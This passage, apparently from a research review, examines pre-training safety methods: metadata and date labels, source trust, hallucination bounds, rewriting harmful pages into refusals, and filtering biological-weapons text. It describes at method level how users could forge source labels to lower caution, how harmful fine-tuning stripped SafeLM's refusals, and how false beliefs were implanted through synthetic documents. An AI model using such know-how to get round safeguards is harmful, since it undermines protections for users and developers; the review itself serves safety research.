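JT-Safe used the opposite order, training on general text first and DWC afterwards. The early plain text probably protects it from such a severe collapse, but Gao and colleagues did not test that order. They also did not study how metadata conditioning interacts with post-training, which matters for any model that people use as an assistant.

### Why meaningless labels worked

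Grouping pages by origin seems to be enough to produce MeCo's gain, so the model may not need to learn which sources to rely on. Hashing each domain name into a random string such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0 left the average at 56.7. Short topics written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well, at 56.6.

Every page from a website carries the same string, so the model can still learn what those pages have in common, even if the string doesn't reveal the site's name. But the groups had to be fairly narrow. Scores dropped when the researchers kept only the ending of each address, such as "org", or when they gave all the less common sites the single label "unknown".

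The result with random strings is consistent with the model learning something about reliability. If accurate text usually follows a certain string, the model could come to associate that string with accuracy, as it could with a name. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to give more weight to useful groups, or may simply end up with a better-organised picture of its data, but they don't claim to know which.

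Fan and colleagues removed even the grouping by putting the same five new tokens in front of nine out of ten training sequences, so the tokens carried no information about any particular document. The average on their nine benchmarks still rose from 46.7 to 47.1, compared with 47.7 with full web addresses. Adding boundary tokens with nothing between them had no effect. The trained model used the five tokens differently for good and poor documents, which suggests that it had learned on its own to track quality with them. If so, part of the benefit of metadata comes from giving the model somewhere to store its own estimate of document quality.

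*URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports a failed attempt to reproduce MeCo's gain on educational web pages. The MeCo model and the plain model both averaged 46.7. Using full web addresses, with 10% plain text mixed in throughout, raised the average to 47.8. The researchers suggest that differences in data, models and testing software may explain why their results differ from MeCo's.

The two groups also disagree about how much of the address matters. Gao and colleagues got nearly the same score with domain names as with full addresses. Fan and colleagues got 47.2 with the domain name alone, 46.9 with the rest of the address and 47.7 with both. They conclude that the domain mostly conveys a page's format and quality, while the rest conveys its topic.

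The experiment with random strings fits the earlier finding that fine-grained quality scores and topics help, while coarse ones do not. The strings are meaningless but very fine-grained, since each website has a different one.

### Short prompts

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that training on web addresses helped only when the prompt was long. With five solved examples before each question, the model trained on addresses scored 47.8 and the plain model scored 46.7. With the question alone, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Gao and colleagues also got their main results with five examples per question, so their gains may not carry over to short prompts either.

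Higuchi and colleagues had already found the likely reason in their artificial data. They generated sequences of symbols from grammars with five levels of rules. For each level they chose one of two rule sets at random, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The metadata named the rule sets for none, one, three or all five levels. Half of the training sequences included this metadata, and the other half had blank tokens in its place.

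The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sequence, without metadata, and checked whether its continuation obeyed the rules. The table shows the percentage that did.

| Levels named in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| Five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

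When the model was given five symbols, detailed labels made it perform very badly. With 25 or more, models trained with partial labels did somewhat better than the model trained without labels, and the model trained with complete labels did about as well as the one without.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the model's task in two. For a prompt x, a continuation y and a possible label j,

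p(y|x) = Σⱼ p(y|x, j) p(j|x)

To continue a text well, the model has to infer what kind of text it is, p(j|x), and predict how that kind of text continues, p(y|x, j). Labels make the second task easier to learn, but they give the model less practice at the first because they supply the answer. A long prompt makes up for this by making the kind of text obvious. The researchers trained probes to detect the grammar and confirmed that models trained with labels were worse at the first task when the prompt was short. After five symbols, the probes did no better than chance on models trained with three or five levels of metadata, but did much better on the unlabelled model.

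An artificial grammar exaggerates the problem because five symbols reveal much less than a short English question, which usually makes its topic clear. But these models failed even though half of their training sequences had no labels, compared with 10% in MeCo. This suggests that mixing in plain text may not be enough to fully protect a model with labels as detailed as those in JT-Safe-V2.

China Mobile seems to have had the same problem. In the JT-Safe-V2 report, Feng and colleagues write that the model often fails to recall relevant background when a user's instruction is concise, "resulting in performance degradation". This is a weakness in a safety method because many harmful requests are only a sentence long.

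They add a prefix to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before the user's message. The prefix asks for qualities such as careful deliberation and putting safety first. During post-training, they pair prefixed requests with a teacher model's answers, filtered for quality and safety, and at inference they include a prefix by default. They say this activates knowledge from DWC. But the prefix contains general advice, not the source or date of a document, and training on well-chosen answers would probably improve a model that had never seen DWC.

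A developer could also train the neglected skill directly by putting the metadata after the document and leaving it unmasked, so that the model has to infer the label from the text. When Fan and colleagues tried this, detailed topic descriptions raised the average to 47.3, as much as when they came before the document, while web addresses hardly helped, at 46.8. The researchers did not test whether this arrangement does better on short prompts.

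### Using and forging labels

A model trained with metadata also responds to a label in the prompt. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 passages with no prompt, and then again with the address en.wikipedia.org as the prompt. An automatic classifier rated the text for toxicity. Adding the address made both the plain model and the MeCo model less toxic. The MeCo model's toxicity fell further, to several times lower than the plain model's without the address. This shows that the model imitates Wikipedia's tone, but the test included no user requests, and the same model may still answer a request for help with a crime.

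The address also affected how well the MeCo model answered questions. On CommonsenseQA, without solved examples, it scored 54.7 with no address and 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. With the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, it scored 53.6. When the researchers invented a suitable address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The plain model gained only 0.1 points from the same addresses, so most of the effect depends on training with addresses. *MAPLE* (2026) similarly reports that, for news text, keeping web addresses and places of origin in the training data brought a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of adding them to the prompt.

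Labels that do little for learning can still be useful for control. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the researchers amplified a label's effect by computing the model's scores for the next token both with and without it. If s₀ is a token's score without the label and sₘ its score with it, they used

s = s₀ + γ(sₘ − s₀)

Setting γ to 1 gives the label its ordinary effect, and a larger γ exaggerates it. With a label for health articles and γ = 1.5, GPT-4o's average rating of the model's continuations of medical sentences rose from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10. A plain model did not benefit from the same treatment. But a strong label can also make the model sound like its supposed source while getting facts wrong. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 4, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

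A user can forge a label by writing it in the prompt, and invented addresses work. Feng and colleagues hope that a high-risk label, or the name of a known propaganda outlet, will make the model cautious. A user who wants less caution could present a harmful text as a low-risk document from a government laboratory. A developer can make this harder by deleting the boundary tokens from anything a user types, but the user could still describe a false source in ordinary words or imitate its style.

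Imitation works, according to Castillo and colleagues, because a model without a label has to infer the source from the text so far. This inference, they write, "belongs to whoever writes the context". If the training data comes from Wikipedia and Reddit, a few sentences in the style of Reddit can be enough to make the model write like Reddit. A label supplied by the developer removes the need to guess, but the user can contradict it as long as it is in the same token stream as the user's text.

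Their solution is to give labels a separate input. In their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, one network processes the labels and a second reads and writes the text. The second network can use information from the first but cannot change it. The labels describe each stretch of text as it comes, using 844 features of meaning that the researchers extracted from another language model's activations. In tests against comparable open models, steering through the label input withstood adversarial prompts that defeated steering by ordinary instructions. This protection depends on a developer setting the labels. Otherwise, the model predicts the labels for the next passage from the text so far, including whatever the user wrote.

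## Testing whether source and date labels make a model more truthful

China Mobile argues that labels make a model more truthful because they reduce its uncertainty about the next token, and less uncertainty leads to fewer false statements. Almost any informative label reduces that uncertainty, but whether this leads to fewer false statements depends on what the model is uncertain about. A date can settle which president an article refers to, but it cannot supply a fact that the training text never mentions.

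### The birthday problem

Feng and colleagues rely on an analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) for the link between uncertainty and falsehood. The paper opens with a small test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will make such errors even if its training text contains no false statements.

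Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a tester mixes true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones. A language model can sort them by accepting every statement to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. The proof shows that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and the threshold is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pre-training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

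Sorting is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, so the model can only know the ones it has read. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate s, the share of training statements that are the only mention of their fact. With N training statements and 364 wrong dates for each person, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

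error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.2, the second term is about 0.005 and the third is about 0.015. A calibrated base model will get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong if questions about people come up as often as those people do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model would get at most 20.1% wrong, so 18% is close to the lowest possible error rate for a calibrated model.

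The proof holds even if the model memorises all 20 million birthdays it saw once. Their share of the training text matters because it gives an estimate of how much is missing, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements in a sample concern people who appear only once, then about a fifth of new questions will concern people who don't appear in it at all. The training text usually gives a date when it discusses a birthday, so the model also gives one when asked about one of these people, and its guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. Labelling pages can't prevent these errors, because the people aren't mentioned on any page.

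*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced an earlier form of this bound, and *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested it in simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, as the theory predicts.

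A developer can also reduce these errors by training the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues stress that only base models have to hallucinate, and they attribute much of the hallucination that remains after post-training to how answers are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model always improves its expected score by guessing. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, so it should not guess at birthdays.

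The table lists common causes of false statements, most of them from Kalai and colleagues, and what a label could do about each.

| Cause | Example | Could a label help? |
|---|---|---|
| The training text lacks the fact | A private person's birthday | No |
| The fact has changed | Naming a former prime minister as the current one | Yes, if the model also knows which date the question is about |
| The training text repeats a falsehood | A conspiracy theory | Perhaps, if the model learns which sources to discount |
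| The model is bad at the task | Counting the letters in a word that it reads as a few tokens | No |
| Graders reward guessing | A confident date instead of "I don't know" | No |

### Dates and outdated facts

Date labels are best suited to stopping a model from naming an outdated office-holder, and researchers at Google tested this use well before JT-Safe. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) started from T5, a model that fills gaps in text. They trained one version on news sentences from 2010 to 2018, each with a prefix such as "year: 2014", and a second version on the same sentences without the prefix.

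They then tested both on statements whose answer changes over time, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", which should be Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The version without dates predicted that Theresa May was the head of the British government in 2011, while the version with dates correctly predicted David Cameron. Dhingra and colleagues suggest that a model without dates averages over conflicting statements and tends to pick the name that was most prominent over the whole period covered by the training data.

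The overall gain was modest. On a 0-to-100 score of how closely an answer's words match the correct ones, the model scored 29.6 with dates and 28.1 without them on questions about 2010–18. On questions about 2019–20, after the training text ended, it scored 22.2 with dates and 19.8 without. The version without dates also seems to have received the test questions without a year, so it had to guess which year each one was about. Given that handicap, a difference of 1.5 points is surprisingly small. More encouragingly, larger models benefited more. Averaged over all the years, dates made no difference to a model with 110 million parameters but added 2.1 points to one with 11 billion.

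The later gain came from the dated model being better at carrying unchanged facts forward. None of the models predicted a fact that had changed after 2018. The dated model's confidence also fell faster for facts that had changed before, which is useful in a model that will stay in service for years. Updating it took much less training than starting over. Training it for 10,000 further steps on a mix of old and new articles matched 300,000 steps of retraining.

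An article published in 2018 may be about 1940, so its publication date may not match the events it describes. Only 3.9% of the news sentences mentioned a year from the training period, so for nearly all the rest the prefix was the only explicit date.

More recent work suggests that models still need help with dates. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models could tell the right period for a past fact from wrong ones. The best model was fully correct on only 6% of the facts. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that specialise in facts tied to a year. Disabling them damaged recall of such facts but left general ability intact. These heads respond to a year in the prompt, so a date label could plausibly work through them too.

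A stricter method is to prevent the model from using text written after the question's date. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. For each question, they switched off every network whose training text ran past that date. This cut errors that drew on later knowledge by up to 15%, with little loss in general performance.

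All of these methods work only if the system has the date that a question is about. People who ask for the current prime minister rarely give the date, but a developer can easily put it in the system prompt. Questions about the past are harder to date when they don't state the period.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the strongest evidence that marking good sources helps a model remember facts. They trained small models on biographies of invented people so they could count exactly how many bits of knowledge each model stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures.

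They then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. When the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction shrank to a factor of two. With the token and 300 exposures to each fact, the models stored as much as they had with 100 exposures and no junk. The models benefited from the token without being told what it meant, which fits the finding that hashed web addresses worked as well as real ones.

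This result shows that a label can help a model memorize facts, but not that it helps the model judge which sources to trust. The junk described 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. It was not false and did not contradict the useful biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li used junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm even without the token. The label therefore helped by keeping the models from using capacity on facts that appeared too rarely to learn. This improves recall of well-covered facts, but not of the rare facts behind the birthday problem.

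To test trust, an experiment needs sources that are sometimes wrong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, built one with a 2.8-billion-parameter model called Pythia:

1. **Disguise the facts.** They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, so that a training question might be "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen".
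2. **Create two sources.** They added statements of who each alias stood for, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and put one of two random six-letter tags in front. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and statements with the second never did.
3. **Introduce new aliases.** In a second round of training, the model read statements about new people under both tags, this time all correct and with no questions to check them against.
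4. **Test.** The researchers asked about the new people.

The model answered better when the statement had the reliable tag. It had learned which tag was reliable and applied this to new claims. The effect was small but held across 20 repetitions with different random tags. It became noticeable at one billion parameters and increased with model size, so it could be larger in a model like JT-Safe.

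However, on a more direct test that asked for the person's name, a brand-new tag did better than the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. Also, when the tags were highly dependable, the model absorbed false statements from the trusted source more readily than true ones from the distrusted source. A developer's occasional mistakes in labeling credibility may therefore do more damage if the labels are mostly right.

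In the experiment, Pythia learned to discount the second tag because other training examples contradicted it. A source label such as "preprint" would need the same kind of evidence to work.

Ordinary models already seem to have learned a lot about sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different sources in the prompt, and found that the models ranked the sources' credibility in much the same order. But repeating a claim from a low-credibility source could reverse the preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a subject from a reliable source and ignore an unreliable one. In one version, the unreliable source still influenced 24.0% of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.8% by GPT-4o and 43.1% by Llama 3.3 70B. These models are no longer current, but they failed to apply a distinction that the instructions had already given them, so more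 labels in pre-training might not fix the problem.

### Citing sources and marking entities

A source label could also help people check a model's answer, if the model can recall where it learned a fact. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 synthetic documents about invented people. Each document had its own identifier. They further pre-trained the model on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

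The results depended heavily on where the identifier was placed. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. When its answer was right, it cited the right document 47.3% of the time. This placement increased the number of training tokens by about 80%. An identifier at the end of the document worked reasonably well only if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

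Putting the identifier once at the beginning, where JT-Safe-V2 puts its metadata, gave poor citations and much worse answers than the other positions. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model learned to rely on an identifier when recalling a fact, and the questions did not include one. They did not mask the identifiers or finish pre-training on plain text, so their result probably overstates the risk for a developer who does both. But it suggests that a label at the top of a page is a weak way to attach a source to each fact on it.

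JT-Safe-V2 also lists the people and organisations in a document, and an earlier experiment gives some support for this. In *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining*, Rosset, Xiong and colleagues marked such entities in the input and also trained the model to predict them. Their model recalled facts better than GPT-2 and answered questions better without special training. This result may not carry over to JT-Safe-V2, because China Mobile masks its metadata, so its model receives the entity labels but isn't trained to predict them.

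### When the training text comes with a warning

JT-Safe's risk labels can make the model more truthful only if it relies less on training text that carries a warning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study that tried to make models treat false claims as true, includes the most direct test of such warnings.

One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each that treated it as true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The fine-tuned model applied the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended it when another model argued against it. Claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were less robust.

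Slocum and colleagues then added a warning to the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. The model easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when the researchers showed it one and asked, but it didn't use this ability when it learned from them.

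Apparent credibility made no clear difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model absorbed the claims equally well. Consistency and direct repetition mattered much more. For most claims, belief appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Pythia learned to discount a meaningless tag, while a much larger model ignored a warning in plain English, probably because different things helped each model predict its training text. Pythia could predict its training questions better by discounting statements with the second tag. In the cake experiment, every warning preceded a document that asserted the claim, so learning the claim was the best way to predict the text. JT-Safe's pre-training falls somewhere between the two, because learning what a warning means should help prediction more when the same risk labels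 appear on many documents and other pages may contradict the false ones, but the model also trains on popular falsehoods many times.

Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe already put a simple label, a masked tag, in front of each false document. The tag made the model less likely to bring up the document's false claim in unrelated conversations, but it hardly affected whether the model accepted the claim when asked. JT-Safe's masked risk labels could similarly produce a model that seldom volunteers a falsehood but still repeats it when asked directly.

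One kind of warning did work for every type of claim. The researchers replaced the documents with chats in which the system prompt described the claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer accepted the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction worked only partially when placed at the top of a document. Because pre-training text is mostly documents, a developer who knows that a passage is false has better reason to delete or rewrite it than to rely on a label above it.

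## Rewriting harmful documents so that they explain the harm

To train SafeLM, Maini and colleagues recontextualised harmful web pages, meaning they rewrote the pages to explain the harm. The resulting text, called SafeWeb, contains more than 100 billion tokens. They compare the approach to schooling, where children learn about violence and injustice in a classroom with a teacher who explains why these things are wrong.

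### Scoring documents from 0 to 5

The pipeline first gives every document a safety score, where a higher score means a less safe document. Each document gets the score of its least safe passage, so a single unsafe passage is enough to give the whole document a high score.

| Score | Typical content | What happens to the document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | It stays as it is |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | A model rewrites it |
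| 2 | Casual medical or legal advice, brief mentions of political or religious beliefs | A model rewrites it |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons or self-harm | A model rewrites it |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activity | It becomes a refusal dialogue and a moral lesson |
| 5 | Threats, instructions for crimes, someone's private data | It becomes a refusal dialogue and a moral lesson |

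This scale covers a lot of ordinary writing, since much of the news mentions political beliefs. The worked example in the scoring instructions, a sentence saying that people should overthrow a corrupt government, gets a 4. The scale's definition of safety, like JT-Safe's, therefore extends to political opinions.

GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages and gave a short reason for each score. For the full collection, Maini and colleagues used two cheaper classifiers: the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, given the same instructions, and a smaller model trained on scored examples. They kept the higher of the two scores because they preferred false alarms to missed harm.

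Some of the models tested gave harmless pages strangely high harm scores. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. A small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for "illegal activity". A mistaken 3 probably does little damage, because the page is only rewritten more gently, but a mistaken 4 is worse because it turns a harmless subject into an example of something to refuse.

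### Rewriting the milder documents

Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the documents scored 1 to 3. For each one, the pipeline picked a format at random, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script or a conversation between a parent and a child. The model's instructions were to write for middle school students, keep all the core ideas, and make every sentence safe out of context, with an explanation beside each sensitive idea.

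These requirements conflict. Maini and colleagues found that their early prompts, which asked for a summary or a respectful rephrasing, produced text that left out important details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better.

Their published example starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes where the bodies of the three Black victims are in the picture and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is mostly website clutter. In the new version, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that these killings were called lynchings, connects them with racism and says that everyone deserves to be treated with kindness.

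The new version explains why the killings were wrong, which the caption doesn't. But the excerpt that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the town, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs. It also adds trees, which the caption doesn't mention (the mob in Duluth used a lamp post). The missing date and place are the kind of context that JT-Safe's labels supply, so a developer could combine the methods by attaching the original page's date, place and source to the rewritten text.

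### Turning the worst documents into refusals and lessons

For documents that scored 4 or 5, Maini and colleagues kept the subject but not the text. Suppose a forum post gives the home address of the union official from the Port Ellery story and urges readers to frighten the official's family. It would go through two conversions:

1. **Refusal dialogue.** A model writes a conversation in which one person asks for something harmful that the post contains, here the address. The other person declines without insulting the first, explains that publishing the address could put the family in danger, and offers to help write a complaint to the union. The pipeline replaces "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations. Maini and colleagues call this dataset RefuseWeb.
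2. **Moral lesson.** Llama-3.1-8B turns the dialogue into an article of the kind found on educational websites, perhaps on why people should keep others' addresses private. This dataset is called Moral Education.

The refusal dialogues closely resemble the examples that developers already use in post-training. The main difference is that the model reads them while it is still learning the language. The moral lessons are closer to adding context, because they explain a harm in ordinary prose with no assistant present.

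### What each ingredient added

Maini and colleagues compared the ingredients by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. They then gave every model the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and the same benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. The table gives each model's ASR on standard sets of harmful requests after the fine-tuning.

| Pre-training data | ASR | Change from the row above |
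|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | |
| Only documents with score 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

Deleting every document with a score above 0 made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten documents more than reversed the damage. Rewriting alone lowered the ASR by 5.2 points compared with training on raw data, which is the fairest comparison because the raw data includes the harmful documents in their original form.

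Each row keeps the ingredients of the rows above it, so the table can't show what refusals or moral lessons would do alone. The lessons come from the dialogues and probably teach some of the same things, so whichever was added later would look less useful. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures the refusal dialogues lowered the ASR by more. They also don't report a model that received the refusal dialogues in post-training instead, so some of the 8.5 points could come from seeing more refusals, regardless of when in training the model sees them.

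In the paper's 2025 NeurIPS version, Maini and colleagues report a larger headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. That result also depends on harmfulness tags in the training text and on SafeBeam, a method of choosing the model's output that uses those tags. Rewriting alone accounts for about a sixth of the 30.4-point fall. Timing may matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models using the ordinary method of choosing output benefited when the interventions started early.

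In the independent test by Shang and colleagues, the released SafeLM had an ASR of 0.80% after training on GSM8K, compared with 14.16% for SmolLM2, a standard model with the same post-training. However, *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM's ASR rose above 75% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, and that rewriting failed to prevent unsafe answers in an artificial medical world. SafeLM's training therefore seems to protect against accidental damage much better than against deliberate attempts to remove its refusals.

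### General ability and over-refusal

If rewriting loses facts, the model's general knowledge should decline. Maini and colleagues tested for this on nine benchmarks. The table shows three of them and the average. TriviaQA tests recall of facts, and MMLU covers school and university subjects.

| Pre-training data | Average of nine | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 42.8 | 7.0 | 35.2 | 27.4 |
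| Only score 0 | 42.7 | 5.7 | 34.6 | 27.1 |
| Plus rewritten documents | 43.5 | 7.7 | 33.0 | 28.7 |
| Plus refusals and moral lessons | 42.9 | 4.7 | 33.3 | 28.8 |

The averages are nearly equal, and Maini and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't harm general ability. But some of these benchmarks were so hard for the models that the scores couldn't reveal any loss of ability. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets 25%. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing gets 20%, the four models scored between 18.8% and 20.9%. On TriviaQA, which is more informative, the model trained on rewritten documents scored 2.2 points below the raw-data model. This small drop is what one would expect if rewriting sometimes loses details, as in the Duluth example.

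Shang and colleagues found a much larger gap, with SafeLM averaging 27.42% on four benchmarks and SmolLM2 averaging 48.00%. The safety data probably explains little of this gap. SafeLM scored 26.56% on MMLU and SmolLM2 scored 49.55%, but a model Maini and colleagues trained on raw data had scored only 27.4%. SafeLM's low score therefore seems to come from how they trained all their models. Even so, nobody has shown that this recipe preserves ability in a more capable model.

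To test for over-refusal, Maini and colleagues sent each model 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers as helpful, off-topic, partial refusals or full refusals. They conclude that safety pre-training does not increase over-refusal and may even reduce it, but in their introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

### When deletion works

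The finding that deleting harmful text made a model less safe seems to conflict with the results of O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents about biological weapons from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted the models to have little knowledge of these weapons, even after someone had downloaded the weights and tried to train them on the subject.

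Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a technical list, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents. The second uses a small classifier to select which of these to remove. Because the word search needs so little computing, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strongest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

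O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but relatively harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%, where guessing gets 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

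The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training defences had. When Shang and colleagues later fine-tuned a filtered model on GSM8K, its score on the biology questions rose only from 24.63% to 25.19%. The score of a different model, which had "unlearned" the same material after pre-training, rose from 28.07% to 36.25%.

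O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, though good data for such an attack may be expensive to collect. A simpler way around the filter is to put the missing information in the prompt. When given a passage containing the answer, filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. This is a serious weakness for a model that can search the web, unless the information is hard to find there.

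They also tried malicious rewriting, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled biology papers with false information. Adding these papers to the training data gave no clear benefit over deletion and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the models still picked up the vocabulary from the false papers, which helped them guess.

Deleting whole documents also removes harmless biology text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens to try to avoid this. According to *DETER* (2026), token-level filtering keeps more of the useful knowledge and becomes more effective as models grow.

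### When toxic text helps

Other researchers have added harmful text on purpose. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the message board 4chan. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% of the total, and didn't label, rewrite or explain the posts.

Their reasoning starts from how a network represents concepts. Each concept roughly corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and a network usually has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

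Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

An entanglement of 0 means a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)). Li and colleagues trained a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, which makes this minimum about 0.43. When one concept was rare in the training data, its direction was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of it reduced its entanglement.

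If a model trained on clean text represents toxicity in almost the same direction as slang, a developer who suppresses toxicity will also suppress slang. Training on more toxic examples could separate the two directions, so that the developer can suppress toxicity without suppressing slang.

The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and models trained on data with 10% 4chan text. It gives the toxicity of their output, from 0 to 100, on prompts from the Toxigen benchmark. Steering means pushing the model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. DPO is a post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

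| Method of reducing toxicity | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Asking for respectful text in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Toxic data made the base model worse, but every method of reducing toxicity then worked better. Weak steering had little effect on how well either model predicted ordinary text. Strong steering did more damage, especially to the model trained on 4chan, which scored 2.63 but became considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of steering began to shrink once 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data.

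Li and colleagues also tested a form of metadata conditioning, in which each training text began with a sentence that labeled it toxic or non-toxic. With a non-toxic label in the prompt, toxicity on Toxigen fell to 18.99, almost as low as with 4chan data and weak steering. But on a second benchmark, Real Toxicity Prompts, the labels lowered it only from 31.15 to 30.09, while 4chan data and weak steering lowered it to 20.09.

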